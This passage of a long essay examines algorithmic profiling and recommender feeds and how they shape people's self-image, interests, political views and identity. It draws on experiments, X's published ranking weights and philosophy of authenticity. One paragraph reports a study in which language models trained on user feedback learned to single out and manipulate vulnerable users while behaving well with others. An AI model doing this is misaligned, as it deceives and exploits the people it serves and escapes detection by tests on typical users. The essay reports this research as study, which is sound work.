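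With the encouraging caption, students rated their own appearance about the same whether they were told the advertisement was personal (2.37 on a four-point scale) or random (2.30). With the insulting caption, they rated themselves much lower when told it was personal (2.01) than when told it was random (2.62). A control group that saw no advertisement averaged 2.35, and none of the four other groups differed significantly from it. Nearly half the gap between the two insulted groups arose because students who saw the random insult rated themselves above the control group. Also, students who were told the insult was personal didn't find it any more personal than those told it was random. Petro acknowledges that she therefore can't be sure what caused the difference.

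In a 2018 experiment that Petro describes, career recommendations apparently based on women's whole Facebook history influenced how they saw themselves, more so if they attributed the recommendations to themselves and not to the system. *Investigating the Effects of Behavioral Targeting Ads on Consumers' Purchase Decisions*, a conference abstract, reports that people preferred a targeted advertisement to an ordinary one only when it implied something good about them. This result concerns their opinion of the advertisement, so it is compatible with the one Petro describes, since people can dismiss an insulting advertisement and still feel worse.

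Language models can show people many labels for themselves at once, along with the evidence for them. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. Each user rated about twelve inferences, half chosen by the user and half chosen by the tool as the most sensitive. The users rated 77 per cent of the 215 inferences as accurate. They were mostly curious, with an average comfort of 3.97 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences they found both intrusive and surprising. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She also objected that the tool had treated a single request as a lasting habit.

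That 77 per cent is less impressive than it looks. In a classroom experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same vague personality sketch, and they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Monteiro and colleagues also didn't measure whether participants' views of themselves had changed.

### Negotiating with a profile

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) studied ASPECT, software that uses a language model to profile how someone communicates at work. Twenty employees of one organisation exported 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chat messages. The model searched these for evidence on 23 traits, such as talkativeness and humour, and then rated 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot", from 1 to 5. The employees rated the same statements about themselves before they saw the model's ratings.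 They then compared the two sets and read the quotations behind the model's ratings.

The ratings matched exactly in 24 per cent of cases and differed by 1.39 points on average. Random ratings would match 20 per cent of the time and differ by 1.6 points, so the machine's ratings were only slightly better than chance. It was better at identifying which statements fitted a person more than others. It greatly overrated how precise people were, partly because professionals tidy their messages before sending them.

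The employees then discussed the ratings trait by trait, which gave 411 evaluations. They agreed with the machine in 141, rejected its rating in favour of their own in 142, and adopted its rating in 31. The figures for compromise are inconsistent. Shang and colleagues write that 99 evaluations (24 per cent) ended with the employee seeking a middle ground between the two ratings, but their tally of outcomes lists only 42, with the remaining 55 unclear. On that tally, employees moved towards the machine's rating in 73 evaluations (18 per cent) and rejected it about twice as often.

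Some of the employees who changed their self-ratings seem to have learned something about themselves. One had said that they rarely made people laugh, but the examples showed otherwise. Another reread some tense exchanges and remembered feeling uneasy at the time. In other cases, employees changed their ratings only because they came to understand a word differently. One gave themselves 1 for ingratiation, thinking that it meant sycophancy, then went up to 2 or 3 after learning that ordinary compliments counted.

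The machine captured only idem identity, the person as seen from outside, and not ipse identity, the person's own sense of self. It rated one employee as very talkative, which was true in meetings, but the employee said they weren't comfortable talking so much. They settled on 4 out of 5, which doesn't properly record either the talking or the discomfort. The same person said that their structured way of writing was "how I want to be presented" and not who they were. Whether messages reveal a person depends a good deal on the audience, and opinion is divided. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 8 of 20 people thought that reading a stranger's private messages would let them know that person quite well.

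Shang and colleagues had no comparison group that reviewed an invented profile, and people who see a rival number often drift towards it whatever its merits. They also held only one two-hour session with each person, so nobody knows whether the employees still thought of themselves as funny a month later. (Whether it is good for people to learn about themselves in this way is a separate question.)

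### Treatment by others

A label can affect someone who never hears of it. For years the Dutch tax administration kept a blacklist of more than 270,000 possible fraudsters, and in April 2022 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined it 3.7 million euros for doing so. The authority found that the administration had instructed its staff to judge people's risk of fraud partly by their nationality and appearance, and that many people were wrongly on the list. Some of them couldn't get a payment plan or help with their debts as a result.

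The administration also used profiling in the narrower sense. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a model that learned from past cases assigned risk scores to applications for childcare benefit from 2013, based partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but couldn't see why the model had scored them so high. Parents whom the administration wrongly treated as fraudsters often had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

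How much of this harm the model caused is hard to tell, because the law on repayments was very strict and officials had prejudices of their own. The figures also count the people the state labelled, without measuring how the label affected their view of themselves. But a mother whom officials treat as a cheat has lost some control over how they see her, whatever she thinks of herself, and she can't contest the label if she hasn't seen it.

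People seem to care a lot about who uses a label. The ChatGPT users whom Monteiro and colleagues studied rated their comfort with OpenAI using inferences to improve conversations at 3.75 out of 5 on average. The average fell to 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the inferences. The users felt they had agreed to a bargain only with OpenAI.

Some software also writes in a person's name. Shang and colleagues had a model write replies to imagined workplace situations. The employees ranked the reply based on ASPECT's profile first in 42.5 per cent of cases, a generic reply in 32.5 per cent, and a reply based on their own self-ratings in 25 per cent. Preferences varied a lot, however. One employee compared a nearly right profile to a mask moulded to the wrong face, which is more uncomfortable than a cheap mask that makes no attempt to fit. Colleagues who received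 such replies would be getting to know the profile rather than the employee.

### Caution

People sometimes avoid doing lawful things because they fear what an observer will conclude about them, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The best measurements of it concern surveillance by governments. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the news. According to Reuters, views fell from about 3.0 million a month to 2.2 million within two months and were still below 2.5 million more than a year later. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also did fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

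These falls are large, and the one on Wikipedia lasted far longer than anything measured in the advertising experiments. But totals can't show who stopped reading or why, and some readers may have lost interest in terrorism. Penney partly met this objection by comparing the articles with others on less sensitive topics. Extending these results to commercial profiling is a bigger step. The Snowden leaks came suddenly and involved an agency that people associate with arrests, whereas most people have learned about profiling gradually and expect at worst an irritating advertisement. Moritz Büchi and colleagues, in *The Chilling Effects of Algorithmic Profiling* (2020), consider such effects plausible but call for more empirical research.

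Smaller signs also suggest that profiling may affect what people reveal. Only 145 of the 298 students who took the first part of Petro's experiment sent her their Instagram data, although she offered course credit. Several told her they had second thoughts about sharing it, but others may just have found the download tedious. An employee in the ASPECT study mentioned that their team chatted informally for five minutes before recording a meeting. The software had data only on the formal part, so a profile may describe people as they act when they know they are being recorded.

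Dash and colleagues have built a tool that warns users when a question would reveal something sensitive and suggests another wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that over 94 per cent of the reworded questions no longer linked the information to the user. The tool protects users, but it does so by teaching them to leave themselves out of their own questions, and an assistant that treats such a question as general may give them less useful advice.

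In Monteiro and colleagues' study, however, people who examined ChatGPT inferences about themselves were mostly untroubled. Even the nine with high privacy concerns rated their comfort with the company's use of these inferences at 3.56 out of 5 on average. But the researchers recruited only regular users, 15 of whom used a language model every day, so the study excluded anyone who avoided ChatGPT because it might profile them.

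## How do recommender systems shape interests and choices over time?

An advertising experiment measures how one label affects people within an hour or so. A recommender system selects material for the same person many times a day, often for years, and each of her responses affects what she sees next. Even weak influences could add up this way if they kept pushing in the same direction. The effect depends heavily on what engineers have trained the system to predict, because people respond to many things they wouldn't choose to see more of.

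### From millions of posts to one screen

Large platforms hold millions of items, sometimes billions, and can show a user only a tiny fraction of them. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together how the software makes its selection from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They describe four stages, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives the same four:

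1. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules, such as spam or nudity, or flags them so that a later stage can push them down.
2. Candidate generation cuts the rest to about 500 items that might interest this user. Some platforms mostly take new posts from accounts she follows. Others use a smaller, faster version of the model that does the ranking.
3. Ranking gives each candidate a score for this user at this moment and sorts the candidates by score.
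4. Re-ranking adjusts the order. Ranking scores each item separately, so it could fill the top ten places with ten posts about the same scandal. Instagram's Explore page, for example, applies a penalty to successive posts from one author.

Moderation usually removes the same items for everyone, while the other three stages depend on the user's profile. A reader who never sees an article can't tell which stage dropped it, or whether anyone wrote it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of code that the social network X published in August 2026, describes how the system handles a request for one feed. It gathers a few thousand posts, keeps the 50 with the best scores and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case a final check removes some.

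### Scoring a video

On most platforms the score is mainly a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do. The industry calls these actions engagement. Thorburn and colleagues illustrated the sum with a simplified formula, which Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity, reproduces:

> Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

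Pr stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the user will spend looking at the item. Machine learning models predict both from records of how this user and similar users behaved. The company sets the weights by hand or uses another algorithm that optimizes them for an overall aim, such as bringing users back. The last three terms lower the score of items that the company would rather not promote.

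Suppose a man opens a video app because he wants to cook more fish. One candidate shows how to fillet a mackerel, and another shows two airline passengers arguing over an armrest. Asked which he would rather see, he would choose the mackerel without hesitation. The model makes these predictions:

| Prediction | Mackerel | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 2% | 4% |
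| Chance of a share | 2% | 1% |
| Expected dwell time | 0.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Neither video comes from a fake account or counts as clickbait, so the penalties are zero. With dwell time in minutes, the mackerel video scores 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.20 + 2.00 = 2.56. The argument scores 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 6.00 = 6.27 and ranks first. Without the term for dwell time, the mackerel video would rank first, with 0.56 to the argument's 0.27. The model correctly predicts that he will probably like the mackerel video and will spend longer on the argument, but dwell time adds so much to the score that his feed fills with arguments.

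Dwell time is a poor guide to what people want. Brown notes that someone might stop at a video for twelve seconds because he enjoys such videos, because he finds this one eye-catching but a waste of time, because he hates it, or because his wife started talking to him. The recorded time is the same in every case. Platforms can reasonably reply that people also misreport their tastes. Many of us would tell a survey that we want documentaries, then happily watch comedies. This is a reason to combine several kinds of evidence, but putting a large weight on dwell time leaves the others little influence.

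Some engineers have tried to make the signal less crude. *LiRank* (2024), a paper on LinkedIn's ranking models, describes a classifier that predicts whether a user will spend longer on a post than, for example, 90 per cent of people spend on posts of the same type in the same position. A fixed threshold of thirty seconds would have favoured long posts. Adding the classifier raised the total time people spent on LinkedIn by 0.8 per cent. Members of Instagram's policy staff and their co-authors write in Lawfare that ranking also uses survey answers and the freshness of posts, and Thorburn and colleagues agree that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Still, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reports that most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted engagement, and that many switched to it from chronological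 order.

### The weights X published

Companies have usually described such signals in words but kept the weights private. X went further in January 2026, when its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the code behind its feeds and update it every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports. People had reason to be sceptical because, according to Social Media Today, X had published incomplete code in 2023 and never updated it.

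On 13 August 2026 X published the weights it actually uses. Antipov (2026) lists them for a Russian security news site in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, an ordinary share 2, a reply 5, and copying the link 20. Pressing "Not interested" has a weight of −43.2, and reporting the post −234. Each second of viewing has a weight of 0.004, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

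X's weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action. The probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to make any difference. Some readers divided the weight of a report (234) by that of a like (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct them.

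X's weights give a closer result for the man who likes fish. Counting only the four predictions in the table, with comments as replies, the mackerel video scores 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.41. The argument scores 0.025 + 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.605 and still ranks first, this time partly because people reply to arguments. But if the model also predicted a 1 per cent chance that he would press "Not interested" on the argument, its score would fall by 0.432, well below the mackerel video's. Any chance above about 1 in 220 would be enough to put the mackerel video first. Users can therefore push back if they press the button often enough for the model to expect it, but the model can't learn from annoyance they don't express while they keep watching.

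X keeps changing the weights. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, listed "Not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708 in December 2026. The penalty has grown, but it has gone from 86 times the weight of a like in August to 79 times. Mick also describes labels that can take away points for predicted replies from posts that fish for replies, though he couldn't confirm that X had switched this on. In October, Musk announced that X was building models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

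Outsiders can see from the published weights how X combines its predictions. They learn much less about why the model predicts that this man will watch an argument for 90 seconds, because that depends on patterns in a very large neural network. Researchers at Leibniz-HBI, a German media institute, similarly doubted in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that partial publication brings clarity while the role of X's Grok AI model remains unclear.

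### How luck can make a profile

Every feed learns partly from behaviour that its earlier versions made possible. A small model shows how far this feedback loop can go even when the user has no preference.

Suppose a music app offers jazz and folk and starts with one recorded click on each. Whenever it picks a song, the probability of jazz equals jazz's share of all past clicks. A listener, Ana, is as likely to click on a jazz song as on a folk song when the app plays it for her. Her first click is equally likely to be on jazz or folk. If it is on jazz, the app has now recorded two jazz clicks and one folk click, so her next click is on jazz with probability 2/3. The probability that her first two clicks are both on jazz is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the probability of two folk clicks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. If the app always picked jazz and folk with equal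 probability, she would click on one of each half the time.

After *n* clicks, any particular sequence with *k* clicks on jazz has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever the order, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) for every number of jazz clicks from 0 to *n*, so in the long run jazz's share of the feed is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In half of all cases one kind of music ends up with more than 75 per cent of the feed, and in a fifth of cases with more than 90 per cent. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

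Early clicks largely determine the final share, because one more click makes little difference to a record of a thousand. If Ana's first three clicks are all on jazz, which has a probability of 1/4, there is a 68 per cent chance that jazz will end up as more than three quarters of her feed. If Ana and Ben, an identical user, both start from one click on each topic, their final shares of jazz will differ by 33 percentage points on average.

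Suppose Ana has no preference among musical genres, but her app labels her a jazz fan and 90 per cent of the music it shows her is jazz. It predicts that her next click will be on jazz, and it is right nine times out of ten. The prediction is as accurate as the bookshop's was for the boy who saw only fantasy novels, but it isn't evidence that she prefers jazz. If she looks at her listening history, she might still reasonably conclude that she does.

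Real systems differ from this model, and some of the differences counteract the loop. Most importantly, modern rankers predict how likely a user is to click on an item *if she sees it*. If Ana clicked on 90 of the 900 jazz songs she was shown and 10 of the 100 folk songs, her rate is 10 per cent for both, and a system that compares rates would not favour jazz. To estimate her rate for folk, the system has to keep showing her some folk songs. This is one purpose of exploration, in which a system shows items that it would not have selected from its current estimates.

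A little exploration corrects the model only slowly. Suppose the app picks one song in ten by tossing a coin and the rest as before. The two kinds of music now return to equal shares in the long run, but if 8 of the first 10 recorded clicks are on jazz, its expected share is still 65 per cent after 10,000 clicks. Giving more weight to recent clicks would let the app follow real changes in taste, but without exploration the app would eventually play only one kind of music. X does explore, as its code can raise a little-seen post by an author with few followers to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. This helps new authors find readers, but it doesn't specifically give readers subjects they have never tried.

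Other differences strengthen the loop. If Ana clicks on 11 per cent of the jazz songs she sees and 10 per cent of the folk songs, jazz eventually takes over the whole feed in the simple model, though very slowly. A post's position also affects how people respond to it. Readers of *Paper Skygest* (2026), a feed on the social network Bluesky that recommends academic papers, were more likely to like or repost a post when it appeared higher up, though this may be partly because the most relevant posts were at the top. To separate the effect of rank from that of relevance, Moehring used an abrupt step in how Reddit's code orders posts, which puts nearly equal posts in different places, and measured how rank affected the number of comments. A system that ignores position counts the extra responses a post gets from its high place as interest in the post, and then ranks it high again.

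Platforms also predict Ana's clicks from those of people in her reference class, so her feed depends less on her own first few clicks. But earlier feeds influenced those people's clicks as well, so chance can still shape the predictions through the group. The people who supply the material adapt too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A reader who then sees mostly uncivil posts from politicians is getting an accurate sample of what politicians now post.

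### Changing the user to suit the feed

In the jazz example, Ana's tastes stay the same and only the system's record of her changes. Over months her tastes might change too, and a system trained to maximise long-term engagement could increase it by changing them.

Suppose a man clicks on 10 per cent of posts about gardening and 8 per cent of posts that make him angry about politics. After seeing ten of the angry posts, he gets a taste for them and clicks on 20 per cent. A system that maximises the chance of a click on the next post shows him gardening. A system that maximises clicks over the next 100 posts shows him politics, because his expected clicks are 18.8 for politics (0.8 from the first ten posts and 18 from the other 90) and 10 for gardening. Nobody needs to have intended this, because training would produce it as it would any other behaviour that raises the score.

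Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to catch such effects before a company releases a system. They learn from past behaviour how users' preferences change in response to what they see, then estimate how a proposed recommender would change them. Since tastes also change for ordinary reasons, they need a standard for acceptable changes, which they call "safe shifts". They measure these against the preferences the user started with and those she would develop if a system showed her items at random. Finally, they train the recommender with a penalty for moving people too far from the safe shifts. In the gardening example, a penalty worth more than 8.8 clicks would keep the man's feed on gardening.

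The method worked on simulated users, whose preferences the researchers knew because they had designed them. Penalised systems stayed much closer to the safe shifts, and the estimates ranked recommenders in the right order. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people's true preferences are not available to check against. The choice of standard is also debatable. A random feed is not neutral, since it would push everyone towards whatever people upload most, and staying near one's starting preferences is a questionable goal for a teenager.

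Two later papers with some of the same authors make the problem look harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining a system's goal when the system can change what people want. Each either allows influence that people would not want or would make the system too cautious to be of much use. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. If profiles allowed a real feed to do the same, a test on typical users would miss the manipulation.

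These results show what could happen, but it is less certain whether commercial feeds shift tastes for their own benefit. A formula like X's adds up a user's predicted reactions to a single post, so it doesn't directly favor posts for their long-term effect on the user. But Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies choose their weights by searching for whatever improves retention, meaning how many users keep coming back. That search could favor weights that build habits, even though each prediction covers only one post.

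### What people see

Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, argues that recommender systems shape people's choices as well as reflect them, and risk reducing people to "predictable data points". He offers no measurements of his own, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts of the claim than for others. Feeds certainly change what people see, probably affect how long they stay on a platform, and sometimes affect what they think. There is very little evidence on whether feeds change people's sense of who they are.

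The best-known worry about exposure is the filter bubble, a term the activist Eli Pariser coined in 2011 for a personalised world in which people see only what they already agree with. Research on Facebook partly supports this. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues found that about half of what the median American user saw in 2020 came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and about 15 per cent from those on the other side. But these figures reflect both Facebook's ranking and users' choice of friends, and people tend to have friends who agree with them even without software.

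On X, by contrast, the recommender seems to favour posts that clash with users' values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that asked 715 users about a standard list of 19 values, including humility and hedonism. Researchers then compared two feeds from each user's account, one of posts from accounts the user followed and the other "For You", which X selects. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in "For You" than posts that fitted them. The researchers explain that people often respond to what annoys them, and the system counts the response as interest. They didn't assign users to feeds at random, so the study shows what people saw but not how it affected them.

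*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose the values they wanted their feed to promote, and software reordered their posts to match. The new order did not correlate with the engagement-based ranking of the same posts. However, the experiment relied on a language model to classify the values each post expressed, and people who have just been asked about their values may choose more idealistic ones than they would at other times.

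Personalisation can also widen the differences between people. Moehring estimated how a personalised system that maximised engagement would change the news readers see on Reddit. Readers who usually commented on articles from credible publishers would keep seeing them, while those who usually commented on articles from less credible publishers would see even more of those.

### Self-control

People often seem to use social media more than they would like. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave smartphone users an app for setting daily limits on their own future screen time. Participants could not easily override the limits and were not paid to set them. Brown reports that 78 per cent set limits strict enough to constrain them and kept using the limits to the end. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

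Someone without self-control problems would not need such a limit, since she could simply stop. So the result is good evidence that people's choices in the moment differ from the choices they would make in advance. Allcott and colleagues also paid another group to cut down for a few weeks. That group kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. From their economic model, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

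The experiment doesn't show how much of this is due to ranking. The limits applied to whole apps, and a chronological feed or a web browser can also keep someone up late. But feeds without engagement ranking do hold people for less time, according to several tests cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Facebook users given a roughly chronological feed spent 3 per cent less time on it after ten days, and their time was still falling. In a three-month test in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. A group of Twitter users who had been on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than others. Together, these figures suggest that ranking accounts for a good part of the time people spend, and that many people would have preferred to spend less. But a chronological feed may also just be duller, and users may have enjoyed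 some of the time they lost.

### Political attitudes

The largest experiments on how feeds affect opinions took place around the 2020 American presidential election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that gave users a chronological feed for three months. This considerably changed what they saw, with more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. It had no significant effect on users' polarisation over issues, feelings about the other party, or political knowledge. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut some 23,000 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

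These null results deserve weight because the studies were large and the researchers chose their measures in advance. But a later critique in *Science* by Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. People who kept their usual feed therefore saw an unusually cautious version of it, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The users had also spent years with engagement ranking, so the studies measured the effect of removing it for three months from people it had already influenced.

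Newer experiments have given mixed results. For *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced recommendations or ones slanted towards one side. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy, even when the slant was heavy-handed. The paper limits this claim to the short term.

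*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect within ten days. The researchers used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 campaign. It moved posts hostile to democracy or to the other party down for some people and up for others. Seeing fewer such posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. The change is small, though the researchers compare it to about three years of the usual rise in hostility between the parties. They targeted one kind of post, while the 2020 experiments changed everything at once, and some of those changes may have cancelled each other out.

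*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, provides the most informative result on the feedback loop. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several matters, including policy priorities and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched the other way did not change comparably. The researchers found that the algorithm promoted conservative material and that users who saw it began to follow conservative activists. These users kept following the activists after the algorithm was off, so its earlier choices still affected their chronological feeds, which probably explains why switching to that feed had no comparable effect.

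This helps explain the null results of 2020, since turning off a recommender doesn't undo the friends, pages and habits people acquired while using it. It also describes X as it was in 2023, and the system has changed a great deal since. Another feed might have promoted something else.

### Identity

Seven weeks of either feed did not significantly change which party people identified with or how warmly they felt about the other side. Party loyalty is the closest these experiments came to measuring identity, and it is known to change slowly. So a feed can change someone's opinions about a news story without changing what kind of person she thinks she is, at least over a couple of months.

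Evidence of wider changes comes mainly from individual stories. Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. Nobody can tell from her account whether the recommendations caused this realisation or whether she would soon have reached it anyway. Machidon cites a 2023 Amnesty investigation which found that TikTok led people who showed an interest in mental health towards videos that romanticised self-harm. If only a few users are vulnerable in this way, the average effect on all users could be close to zero.

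The jazz and folk model illustrates another reason why comparing averages may miss effects on identity. If 1,000 listeners used Ana's app, about a quarter would end up with feeds that were over 75 per cent jazz, and another quarter with feeds that were over 75 per cent folk. The average share of jazz would still be 50 per cent, the same as if the app tossed a coin for each song, so anyone comparing averages would conclude that the app had no effect. The effect appears only in how far apart the listeners are. The 2020 experiments could have detected that kind of spread along party lines, as polarisation, and they found none. Their questions were mostly about politics, so they don't show whether people's tastes, hobbies or ambitions had drifted apart.

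## When does an influence on identity become an unreasonable constraint?

Even if a longer experiment showed that feeds make people's tastes and ambitions diverge, it would still be unclear whether the feeds had violated anyone's privacy, because Agre's definition covers only "unreasonable" constraints and gives no test for them. Parents who raise their daughter in Welsh, take her to chapel and pay for violin lessons settle much of her identity before she is old enough to object, yet few people would call this a violation of her privacy. Hildebrandt's concept of overdetermination has the same problem, since someone has to decide how much room people need to turn out differently.

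To decide when an influence becomes an unreasonable constraint, writers on autonomy have suggested asking whether the person endorses what she has become, whether somebody hid the influence from her, whether she still has enough options, whether she can still shape her own life story, or whether she keeps the abilities that a democracy needs in its citizens. Each question leads to strange answers in some cases, which is easiest to see by applying all five to the same people.

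### Hao, Farah and Ines

Brown invented two of these people. Hao is a bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been with his wife, Jing, since his early twenties, and his attraction to men has faded into the background. He notices that a social media site often recommends content for LGBTQ+ people. He concludes that his online behavior must resemble theirs, and he begins to want to present himself as LGBTQ+ and explore his bisexuality. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family but has made progressive Muslim friends abroad and thinks of herself as progressive. Her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. Annoyed, she concludes that she still behaves like a conservative, so she sees more of her progressive friends and less of her relatives.

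Both may be wrong about why they see these posts, and neither can find out. If Hao lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents, the system may have selected the posts based only on his address. The same goes for Farah if she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents.

The third case develops Zuiderveen Borgesius's example of retouched photographs. Suppose that nobody has used any data about Ines, who is fifteen, but she sees flawless skin and narrow noses in magazines, on billboards and in her friends' posts, and comes to dislike her nose.

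### Does she endorse the result?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about those desires, such as wanting not to want one. In his view, people have a will of their own when they act on the desires they endorse, and are estranged from themselves when they act against those desires. Brown calls the match between the two kinds of desire volitional alignment and treats it as one part of being authentic. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to remain one, but on reflection she would rather paint. On this view, her parents' influence has kept her from being herself, but the same influence has not done so to a colleague who also went into law to please their parents and is glad of it.

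Brown argues that recommender systems work against second-order desires by design because they learn from signals such as dwell time, which don't reveal whether people are glad of what they did. The experiment with screen-time limits supports his claim about how long people use their phones, but it doesn't show which posts they would rather not want to see.

The best-known objection to Frankfurt is that an influence can also change what people endorse. If the man whose feed gave him a taste for angry political posts has come to regard his anger as a civic duty a year later, his first-order and second-order desires match again. Frankfurt's test therefore becomes easier to pass as the feed changes him more thoroughly. The American philosopher John Christman suggested asking instead whether people would reject a desire if they considered how they came to have it. Some users would be appalled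 to learn that a company had made them angrier to sell advertisements, but others would say the feed had opened their eyes. The chapel-going daughter might say much the same about her parents. Christman's version helps people who are ready to reconsider, but does less for those whose standards have changed along with their desires. It is hard to do much better without letting an outsider overrule people's settled view of their own lives.

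Brown adds self-understanding as a second part of authenticity. Much of it comes from other people. In his example, a mother asks her proud, brash son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Brown thinks a feed can prompt the same kind of reflection, as Hao's did. But advice is more useful with a reason. A woman learns less from "take the job" than from "take the job, you would be a great manager". Similarly, telling Hao that people like him enjoyed a post is no use unless he knows whether "like him" refers to his behaviour or his neighbourhood.

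Hao does well on both parts of Brown's test. He endorses his wish to explore his bisexuality, and he would probably still endorse it after learning about the Castro, since he already knew that he was bisexual. Farah also endorses what she is doing, so her feed passes Frankfurt's test. It is a problem under the second part of Brown's test, because she may be fighting a side of herself that doesn't exist. The photographs have estranged Ines from herself if she wishes she did not care about her nose. If she accepts the ideal, their influence passes Frankfurt's test.

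### Should people ask an algorithm who they are?

Casey Doyle, in *Listening to algorithms* (2024), thinks it is out of place to hand questions about one's own mind to AI. His example, as Brown reports it, is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that inferred its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. It would be odd for her to tell a friend, on the evidence of her wristband, that she is angry. Doyle explains the oddity by agentialism, the theory that people have special authority about their own beliefs, desires and intentions because it is up to them to make up their minds. On this view, someone who simply accepts the wristband's reading gives up that job. Doyle draws a parallel with criminal law, where people object when a court treats a defendant as dangerous because he belongs to a group with a high crime rate, and feel entitled to count as exceptions to such generalisations.

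Brown replies that Doyle's argument covers only pure deference, where someone takes the verdict at face value. Hao instead uses his feed to raise questions about whether he is bisexual, which he has to answer himself. Brown adds that facts about similar people can be sensible evidence. For example, someone wondering whether to have a child may well want to know how people with similar lives and personalities have found parenthood.

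The reply works for Hao, but Farah comes close to deferring, since she believes she behaves like a conservative only because of what her feed contains. Agentialism also fits some questions about Farah better than others. She decides whether she intends to keep seeing her relatives. But the number of evenings she spent reading conservative websites last month is an ordinary fact, and a computer's log may well be more reliable than her memory. Anger falls somewhere between these two cases, which may be why the wristband is a good example.

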